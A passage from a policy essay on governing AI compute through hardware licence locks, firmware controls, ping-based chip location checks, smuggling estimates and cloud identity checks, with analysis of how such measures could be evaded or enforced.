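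The comparison with Starlink overstates a chip supplier's power in one respect. The owner of a locked chip already has all the circuits needed for the calculation and can try to remove the lock in a laboratory. A Russian unit can't launch its own Starlink satellites, so it is more like someone who rents chips and depends on equipment that somebody else holds.

### A chip that starts with no allowance

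Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a lock that would be very hard to remove. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, scattered among the circuits that do the calculations. Each block would perform some simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as directing data to the right place, and would do so only while it had permission:

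1. When the chip powers on, each block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. The block generates a random number. The chip sends this out, usually through its owner, to whoever authorizes use.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the licence against the number and verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits.
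5. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
6. The block deducts one from the allowance for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops.

Petrie's chip is off by default because a regulator has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a hidden chip. The 2023 green-light proposal is based on the same reasoning, but Petrie explains how the circuits could keep a chip off by default.

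The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips each had 1,000 blocks, and every block used two licences a day for five years, the authorizer would issue about 3.7×10^12 licences. A 128-bit number has about 3.4×10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new number matches one from any earlier licence is about 1 in 10^26.

Having thousands of blocks makes physical attacks much harder. An attacker might disturb the chip's voltage at the right moment to make a block skip its signature check, or cut and reconnect the block's wiring with a focused beam of ions. Either method might work on one block, but to use the chip, the attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, then repeat the work on the next chip. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400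 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the estimate of 40,000 transistors per block may be too low once a block includes protection against voltage attacks and against people who infer secrets from its power use. But an H100 has room for larger blocks. If each one needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would still use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

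Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend $100,000 per chip, more than twice the price of an H100, so the attack would have to be impractical to repeat thousands of times, not just expensive. But the project would probably look first for older chips without the lock.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose a licence allows 10^21 operations, and treat the allowance as a single total for the whole chip. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the licence lasts

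10^21 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. The direct buyer would need 1,000 such licences, one for each chip, about every four weeks. If the regulator refused to renew them, the whole cluster would be idle within 29 days.

A smaller licence would let the regulator stop the buyer sooner but would require more renewals:

| Operations allowed per licence | Time it lasts | Renewals per chip each year | Most that 1,000 chips can do after a refusal |
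|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.9 days | 126 | 10^23 operations |
| 10^21 | 29 days | 13 | 10^24 operations |
| 10^22 | 289 days | 1 or 2 | 10^25 operations |

The largest licence would let a customer do most of a year's work after the regulator had decided to stop them. With the smallest, the buyer's chips could stop working over a long weekend because the regulator's office was closed and couldn't renew the licence. A monthly licence seems reasonable for ordinary use, and a regulator could issue smaller ones to customers it had doubts about.

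Power failures complicate this because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip restarts. At the interruption rate Meta reported, one of the direct buyer's 125 servers would have a problem every three or four days. If fixing it required switching the server off, its eight chips would need new licences. The regulator would therefore need a system that automatically issued licences within minutes to customers in good standing. Its monthly decision would only be whether a customer was still in good standing.

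Refusing a licence is much more likely to stop a dangerous customer than refusing an update. If it works 90% of the time and one refused customer in 1,000 is dangerous, refusals are justified only if a case of misuse is at least about 1,100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, compared with 20,000 times for updates. But wrongly refusing a licence would also cost much more than wrongly refusing an update. The direct buyer's chips cost $40 million, or about $22,000 a day over five years, so a two-week mistake would waste about $300,000, not counting delayed work.

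A chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a US research organization, for chips that would fall to 1% of normal performance. At that speed, the direct buyer's 1,000 chips would do the work of ten, and a month's computation would take about eight years. The owner could still run a small program to diagnose the problem, but large training runs would be practically impossible.

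### A firmware version for existing chips

Petrie had earlier designed a version that NVIDIA could deliver as firmware, because new circuits can't be added to existing chips. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a new licence. It checks that the identity matches the chip, the licence number is higher than any the chip has used and the regulator's signature is valid. If it finds no valid licence, the chip does no calculations.

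Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last an H100 about six days at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second. Cycles measure time more than work, because they keep passing while a chip waits for data. An owner with badly written software would get less done with each licence, but a regulator that only wants to turn chips on or off can accept that.

The design needs three hardware features. The chip must verify that its firmware comes from the manufacturer, or the owner could write a version without the licence check. It needs rollback protection to keep the owner from reinstalling older firmware. It also needs secure memory that keeps its contents without power, so it can record which licences it has used.

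According to NVIDIA's product description, the H100 verifies its firmware and has rollback protection. Rollback protection requires some secure memory, so Petrie concludes that the H100 probably has all three features. He doesn't know how much of this memory is free, and guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence permanently used one bit, 60 free bits would last five years with monthly licences but little more than a year with weekly ones. If the memory ran out, the chip could send a new random number whenever it needed permission, as in Petrie's later design.

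Petrie estimated that engineers could build a demonstration in three months and a more robust version in six, and that existing chips could support the system within a year. He thought the system would probably be simpler than NVIDIA's mining limiter, since the firmware doesn't have to identify what kind of work the chip is doing. His timeline is plausible for the engineering, although he made it without access to NVIDIA's internal designs. It leaves out the time needed to persuade or compel NVIDIA, which publicly opposes kill switches.

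The firmware version is also easier to attack. A skilled attacker might tamper with the wires that carry the clock signal, or find a single flaw that disables the check on every chip. Rollback protection blocks only firmware older than the minimum version stored in the chip, so an owner who never installed the fix could keep running the flawed firmware indefinitely. Petrie therefore recommends outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

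### How close the technology is to use

Ansari's review, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware. The ratings have four levels. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" that only engineering remains. "Requires R&D" describes plausible ideas without working prototypes, while "speculative" ideas have no clear route to becoming real products. The mechanisms closest to chip licensing receive these ratings:

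| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider restricts a customer's access | Currently deployable |
| Developers report training runs above a threshold | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Chip reliably counts its own operations | Requires R&D |
| Chip enforces a licence in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
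| Supplier slows or disables a chip remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |

The ratings show that it is much easier to cut off users who rent chips than users who own them. A cloud provider can already suspend an account, but a lock that would let a supplier block the use of chips someone else owns still needs research.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Petrie's estimate of one year is much shorter, mostly because it is for firmware rather than new hardware that has to resist skilled attackers. Petrie expected new hardware to take two to four years, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. A government could introduce the firmware version while companies developed the more secure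 hardware.

How secure the lock must be depends on whom it has to stop. Ansari expects that existing features such as signed firmware could stop companies trying to avoid fees or reporting. Well-funded criminal groups could also attack selected chips physically. A national government could take chips apart in specialized laboratories, though repeating this on thousands would be impractical. Ansari considers it more dangerous for such a government to insert a secret flaw during design or manufacturing, since one flaw could unlock every chip.

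### Isolated networks

With the firmware version, the owner of an isolated cluster could email a list of chip identities to the regulator and bring back the signed files. The chips could store several licences, so a power cut would not stop the cluster for long. But the owner could save up licences before doing something the regulator would refuse. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, the regulator ask for attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its own state, to confirm that the chip has used its old ones.

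The version with security blocks largely prevents this because each licence has to match a fresh random number. But it makes power cuts worse, because all 1,000 of the direct buyer's chips would restart with no allowance. If a courier took two days to carry the numbers out and the licences back, the buyer would lose about $44,000 worth of chip time. A bank might accept this, but a hospital or an army probably would not.

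Sending random numbers out also worries people who isolate a network to protect secrets, because a malicious program could hide information in the numbers. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes per round, so 1,000 chips would send 10 megabytes. Copying a 2,000-gigabyte model with a trillion parameters would take 200,000 rounds. A thief could not steal a large model that way but could steal passwords in a single round.

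### A stolen signing key

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences. The damage would be hard to undo in Petrie's 2025 design, because the matching public key is built into the chip's circuits and the regulator could not replace it on chips already made. In the firmware version, an update could replace the public key, but people using licences issued with the stolen key would decline the update.

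Petrie recommends requiring several authorities to sign each licence. Suppose three authorities each have a 1% chance of having their key stolen in a given year, and a valid licence needs two signatures. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The real risk is probably higher, since a government able to steal one key might use the same method to steal another.

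Using different keys for different batches of chips would also limit the damage from a stolen key. If there were ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only a tenth of the chips. The authorities would need secure backups of the signing keys, because a batch would stop working permanently if every copy of its key were lost.

NVIDIA's signing key is another weak point in the firmware version. Someone who obtained the key, or a bribed employee with access to it, could sign firmware that runs the chip without checking for a licence.

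### Owners who decline the update

The firmware version works on an existing chip only if someone installs it and activates the rollback protection. An owner who expects to be refused a licence has a strong reason not to. Petrie proposes that governments require the update by law where they can. Elsewhere, they could make future chip purchases easier to approve for owners who install it, and suppliers could make it a condition of the warranty. Attestation would show that an owner had installed the firmware and could not revert to an earlier version.

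These incentives would work on companies that plan to keep buying chips, and those companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025. Governments would need agreement from only a few owners to cover most existing compute. But Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, so NVIDIA's firmware alone would not be enough.

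The warranty is a weaker incentive. If 5% of the direct buyer's chips fail in a year, free replacements are worth about $2 million, which is little to a buyer who fears losing a $40 million cluster. The second buyer may have no warranty and no plans to buy openly, in which case neither incentive would matter.

A partial rollout could still be useful. If nearly every known owner had installed the firmware, a regulator could concentrate its inspections on the few who had not, though this would not help it find owners it did not know about.

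### Chips already sold

If only new chips have the lock, its coverage depends on how fast the industry grows. If the world's total AI compute doubles every year and nobody retires old chips, the total will be eight times as large after three years, and chips without the lock will make up one eighth of it.

Current growth is faster than that. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This is growth in sales, but if sales grow by a constant factor for long enough, the total in use grows by the same factor. If the total grows by a factor *g* each year, old chips make up 1/*g*^*t* of it after *t* years. With *g* = 2.5, that is 1/15.6 after three years, or about 6%. Sales grew faster before 2024, so the true figure would be slightly lower. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives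 another estimate of growth, 3.3 times a year, based on sales since 2022.

| Yearly growth in total compute | Old chips' share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

Locked chips begin to replace unlocked ones only once they go on sale. If developing them takes 18 months to four years and total compute keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the stock of unlocked chips will by then have four to 39 times today's computing power. This is a strong argument for starting with a firmware lock, even if it is less secure. New chips could then leave the factory with rollback protection already set, so their owners would have no older firmware to return to.

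The old chips also don't get slower as their share falls. They would matter less in a race against companies with the newest hardware, but a government may worry more about someone reaching a fixed level of dangerous ability. If better methods halved the compute needed for that level every year, 1,000 old H100s could do in three years' time what would take 8,000 today.

A lock added to new chips would not affect the 450,000 smuggled chips in Tavenner's estimate. If all of them matched an H100 and one owner could gather them into a single efficient cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days. In practice, they vary in performance and belong to many owners.

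## Resold and smuggled chips

A supplier can't refuse an update, a repair or a licence to a buyer it doesn't know about. Whether the chips are legal or smuggled, the supplier may not know about the second buyer, who got 1,000 of them from a reseller. The third premise, that the supplier can tell which customers to refuse, is hardest to satisfy for smuggled chips, which are the ones governments most want to control.

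### How resale breaks the records

When a server maker ships a new machine, the maker's records identify the user. Suppose the second buyer's 125 servers first went to a cloud company in Japan, which went bankrupt two years later. A liquidator sold the servers to a reseller, who sold them to the second buyer. The maker's records still link the serial numbers to a contract with the cloud company, which no longer exists.

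Chips can also leave their original servers. If a technician regroups the working chips after a few failures, the server maker's list of which chip is in which server will be out of date. This is ordinary maintenance, but from the records alone it would be hard to distinguish from a smuggler splitting up a shipment.

Whether a resale is lawful depends on who receives the chips, because US export rules also cover transfers after the original export, including those within one country. The reseller could normally sell the servers to a Japanese university without a licence, but would need one to sell them to a Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so a buyer there may have a proper invoice and no reason to hide the purchase from its own government.

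A mismatch between the user and the supplier's records is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. Smugglers can also place the original order through a front company, so a match is weak evidence of innocence. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly bought servers from a California company in the names of Thai businesses, intending to send them to China. The seller would have recorded an ordinary sale to Thailand.

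### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, based on their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Tavenner quotes an estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. This figure is lower mainly because it counts actual chips. Many smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100, so the average one counts as about 1.4 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the number of actual chips at 466,000, which is probably the source of the figure Tavenner quotes.

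Epoch AI compares its results with two other estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

All three estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The estimates are also not independent, because ChinaTalk based its own partly on CNAS's.

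Epoch AI started its estimate from court cases and news investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that might be false and increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment affects the estimate more. Assuming that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China, the total would be 600,000 if the known cases make up 25% of it, 1.5 million if they make up 10%, and less than 190,000 if they make up 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud to choose its central value of 25%.

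The other estimate is based on the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first estimate. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both calculations rely on some of the same news reports.

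Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is twice the 1.5% of chips that Plan A expects two cooperating governments to miss. The smuggled share will shrink as companies install new chips, unless smuggling grows as quickly.

Public trade records reveal only a small part of chip resale and smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Kondi considers these figures almost certainly too low. Together, the shipments and purchases amount to less than 1% of the value of the servers in one American criminal case.

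### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing NVIDIA chips to China without a licence. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the server maker, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board. The details that follow are the prosecutors' allegations.

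A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. After delivery, it had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, or one per $31,000 spent. At that price, roughly 16,000 chips went to China in about three weeks, so an annual inspection could easily have come too late.

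To prepare for inspections, the defendants also staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Some stood in a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

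A cryptographic check would have been much harder to fool. Each H100 contains its own private key, which it can use to sign a random number. An inspector who connected a laptop to each server and asked for a signature would have found the dummies immediately, because they had no working chips.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the customer's orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and a colleague allegedly worked to remove the holds. The colleague allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the customer had enough data-center space. Supermicro says the defendants deceived the company and broke its rules.

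If the allegations are true, the supplier had enough information to stop serving this customer, but people who wanted the sales got in the way. Kraakman's followers expect this problem when a gatekeeper earns money from the customers it is supposed to refuse. Outside evidence, such as proof of the electricity supply, would have helped, because a supply large enough for 80,000 chips is harder to fake than a lease. If each chip drew as much power as an H100, the chips alone would need up to 56 megawatts.

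### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

A genuine inspection can also leave it unclear where the chips are. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. When NVIDIA checked the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The other roughly 50,000 could have been in China, in storage or on their way to another site. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

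NVIDIA is still investigating Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is conducting its own investigation. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments.

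Huang changed his position on whether chips are being smuggled. He had previously said there was no evidence that anyone was circumventing the export controls, a claim that the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* disputed. At the Senate hearing, he said he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken NVIDIA's advanced chips to China. He maintained that NVIDIA had followed the rules and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

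The supply chain is complicated, but NVIDIA can do more than read its sales records. It can ask the chips themselves.

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares three electronic ways to check where a chip is after export. With GPS, the chip works out its position from satellite signals and reports it. GPS is accurate to within about 100 meters, but the signals may not reach inside a data center, and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. A chip can also report nearby cell towers, Wi-Fi networks or its internet address, but its owner can manipulate all of these.

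IAPS prefers to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message, or ping:

1. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have traveled.

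Light travels through ordinary optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If the signal makes the round trip in *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* in kilometers must satisfy

*d* ≤ 200,000 × *t* ÷ 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds, therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers of the server.

This works because delays only make a chip seem farther away. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment takes time to forward messages, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. The landmark server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. Suppose the second buyer says its chips are in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there through ordinary fiber would take at least 20 milliseconds. If all 1,000 chips answer a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, they are not in mainland China. A slower reply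 is much weaker evidence, because the connection may just be bad.

Confirming which country a chip is in requires a closer server when the chip is near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a reply that reaches a server there in 10 milliseconds could come from either country. A reply would rule out China only if it arrived in little more than a millisecond, and signing the number could use up much of that time.

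A smuggler could try to make the signal travel faster than the regulator expects. IAPS mentions dark fiber, which is private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. A regulator can allow for this by using the physical speed limit in its calculations instead of typical internet speeds. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometers a second, about 50% faster than light in fiber, but could cover only 1,500 kilometers each way in a 10-millisecond round trip. The margin would still be wide enough for Singapore.

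IAPS estimated that software for this purpose would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. If it covered 100,000 chips, that would be under $10 per chip. The estimate is from an early study and leaves open how many landmark servers a worldwide system would need.

### Stolen keys and GPU fingerprints

A smuggler could also copy the private key out of a chip and onto a small computer in Singapore, which could then answer the pings while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward the pings to Shenzhen, and the extra distance would show up as delay.

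Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On a $40,000 chip, that leaves $20,000 to $40,000 for bribes, shipping and stealing the chip's keys. Researchers have already broken the H100's confidential computing mode at low cost, so regulators shouldn't assume that its keys are safe from an owner with physical access to the chip.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. A thief would find it harder to reproduce the physical behavior of a particular chip than to copy a key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognized previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

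That is promising, but a worldwide system would need an error rate far lower than a small test can measure. If a method identified 100 out of 100 chips correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 3,000 wrong results among 100,000 chips. A fingerprint would also have to stay recognizable as the chip aged, and the test would have to be quick enough that a distant chip couldn't answer in time.

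### What a ping cannot show

Even a perfectly accurate location check does not identify a chip's user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Chips that Chinese developers use over the internet in other countries would also pass the check. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

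A ping also can't locate a chip that doesn't respond, and a smuggler can keep an H100 off outside networks. The regulator learns that the chip is not responding, which may be suspicious, but not whether it is in Shenzhen or unused in storage.

A chip's failure to respond is stronger evidence of diversion when few legitimately held chips also fail to respond. Suppose a regulator pings 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 have been diverted and never respond. If 5% of the other 99,000 also fail to respond in a given month because they are broken, in storage or on isolated networks, the regulator has 5,950 chips to investigate. About 17% of these are diverted, compared with 1% of all the chips pinged.

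Inspectors could make good use of this list, but it is a poor basis for automatic refusals. If each chip is treated as a separate customer, and one diverted chip in 100 would be used for something dangerous, only ten of the 5,950 silent chips would be dangerous. If refusals stopped half of the dangerous uses, each dangerous use would have to be nearly 1,200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify refusing all the silent chips. If the government counted every diversion as misuse, the ratio would fall to about 10, but the average harm from each case would also be much smaller.

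Chips also send no signals in transit, when many diversions probably occur. US authorities have hidden location trackers in selected shipments that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker shows where the box is until someone finds it, and a ping can replace the tracker once someone installs and connects the chips.

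### Pings compared with inspections

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the main options in *Tracking AI Chips*, which Tavenner discussed with Feldgoise in October 2026. They examined five methods:

- An inspector visits the chips.
- The owner mails chips in for inspection.
- The owner shows the chips on video.
- Software keeps an inventory of the chips.
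- The chips provide evidence of their location through GPS, network information or pings.

The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets the criteria.

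They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This result does not depend on one particular guess about wages or smuggling rates, but it comes from calculations rather than field trials and could be wrong if all the scenarios share a false assumption.

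Inspections cost more per chip for small owners. If an inspection costs $10,000, that is $10 per chip for the second buyer, who has 1,000 chips, but $1,250 per chip for a university with eight, and the chips could be moved the next day. A landmark server can ping both owners' chips every hour for almost nothing, but an inspector can open a cabinet, question the staff and look for chips that have stopped responding. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up leads.

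A wider set of checks could cover some of what pings miss. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS study, looks for methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. It separates checks on where chips are from checks on who has them and what they are for:

| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are where the owner says | Expensive and labor-intensive |
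| Live video tour directed by an auditor | The same, at lower cost | Owners can stage it or fake the video with AI |
| Pings | Whether connected chips are in a permitted area | Little information during shipping and storage |
| Know-your-customer check | Who stands behind the buyer | Works before export, not as continuing monitoring |
| Comparison of declared use with company records | Whether the order fits the buyer's business | A front company may have a plausible business |

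Avellar is more favorable to video than the CSET researchers, who did not think it secure enough to rely on. The two views are compatible if video is used only to help decide whom to visit. Avellar suggests using pings first, then ordering a video tour or an inspection when something looks wrong.

Someone must also do the checks. Avellar describes BIS as underfunded and reliant on outdated technology, and does not think the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would fully solve the problem. Exporters could do some checks themselves, or BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. The Supermicro allegations suggest that neither the customer nor the sales staff should choose the auditor.

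### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

NVIDIA already has a tool for part of this work, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. It helps customers monitor their GPUs and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. The tool is free and open source, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

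Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. Customers can use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. NVIDIA also said it would continue visiting customers to check that chips are still where they are allowed to be. Fleet Intelligence appears to remain optional for other owners, including the second buyer if it doesn't rent out its chips.

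The announcement came a few days before Huang's Senate testimony. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). NVIDIA had apparently known for some time that tracking was possible. Its trade association had called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible", but the bill's co-sponsor, Bill Foster, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA has not confirmed his account, which appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

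Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. If Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million, so the software probably reaches less than 1% of today's compute. The new requirement should raise that share quickly, because neoclouds want to buy more chips and NVIDIA can refuse to sell to those that decline it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to use the software if it helped get orders approved, but he worried about the extra work for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

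A smuggler has no such reason to install Fleet Intelligence. But if the Japanese cloud company had used it before going bankrupt, NVIDIA would know when the company's 1,000 chips stopped reporting and which building they were last in. NVIDIA could then ask the liquidator for the buyer's name. Each further resale would make the chips harder to trace, but an investigator could start from the date, the address and the first buyer's name.

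### Which levers regain their force

If investigators establish that the second buyer's chips were diverted, they may know only the chips' serial numbers, or they may also know who is using them. With only the serial numbers, a supplier can refuse a user's request only if it is tied to one of those chips.

| Lever | If the supplier knows only the serial numbers | If it also knows the user |
|---|---|---|
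| Ordinary driver updates | No effect, because anyone can copy the files | Almost no effect |
| Circuit-board firmware and support | The supplier can reject requests for these chips | It can also reject requests made for other chips |
| Warranty repairs | The supplier can reject claims | The same, but the second buyer may have no warranty |
| Renewable licences | The chips stop when their licences expire | The same |
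| New chip sales | No known user to refuse | Suppliers can refuse the user and anyone buying for it |

Identifying diverted chips barely strengthens the levers that are already weak. If the second buyer is in China, independent workshops can still repair its chips. Even if NVIDIA issued a separate driver for each chip and left out the diverted ones, the buyer's chips would lose perhaps a quarter of their relative speed over three years.

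Refusing new sales may hurt more, particularly if the reseller or original buyer is a real business that depends on NVIDIA. A neocloud that has lost track of 1,000 chips might need 10,000 more next year, so it would have a strong reason to find out where the missing chips went and to choose its next reseller more carefully. Refusing sales would have little effect on a shell company set up for one shipment, because it has no future orders to lose.

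IAPS compares location verification with the registers mobile networks use to block stolen phones by identification number. These registers work because a phone, like a Starlink terminal, needs its network every day.

A renewable licence would create a comparable need to connect, because the regulator could require a successful ping before issuing the next licence. Under the monthly licence described earlier, a diverted chip that didn't respond would stop working within 29 days, even if nobody knew who owned it. Honest owners of isolated clusters would need another way to prove where their chips were, such as an inspection before each batch of licences.

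If smuggled H100s are already running without a licence check, their serial numbers mainly help the police and customs officers who might seize them. The numbers might also help a cloud provider if the second buyer tried to rent the chips out through the provider's platform.

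## Cloud accounts and identity checks for rented chips

A renter could train a dangerous model on chips that the cloud provider owns lawfully, keeps in the building listed in its records, runs with up-to-date software and can get repaired under warranty. If the supplier withheld updates or repairs in response, it would harm the provider and all its other customers. To stop only the renter, someone has to act on the renter's account.

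### What a provider can do with an account

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. The companies would have four roles: protecting customers' models and data from theft, keeping records of who used how much compute, verifying customers' identities and activities, and restricting or ending the access of those who break the rules.

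Most of this requires no new technology. Before opening an account, a provider can run a know-your-customer check to establish who the customer is and who controls it. It can ask for registration documents, the owners' names and the source of the money. It can also limit how many chips an account may use, as many providers already do until a new customer has paid a few bills. If something looks wrong later, the provider can lower that limit or suspend the account.

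Lowering a renter's chip limit is useful when the provider is unsure. A renter cut from 1,000 chips to eight could still retrieve its files and finish small jobs, but work that would have taken a month would take more than ten years.

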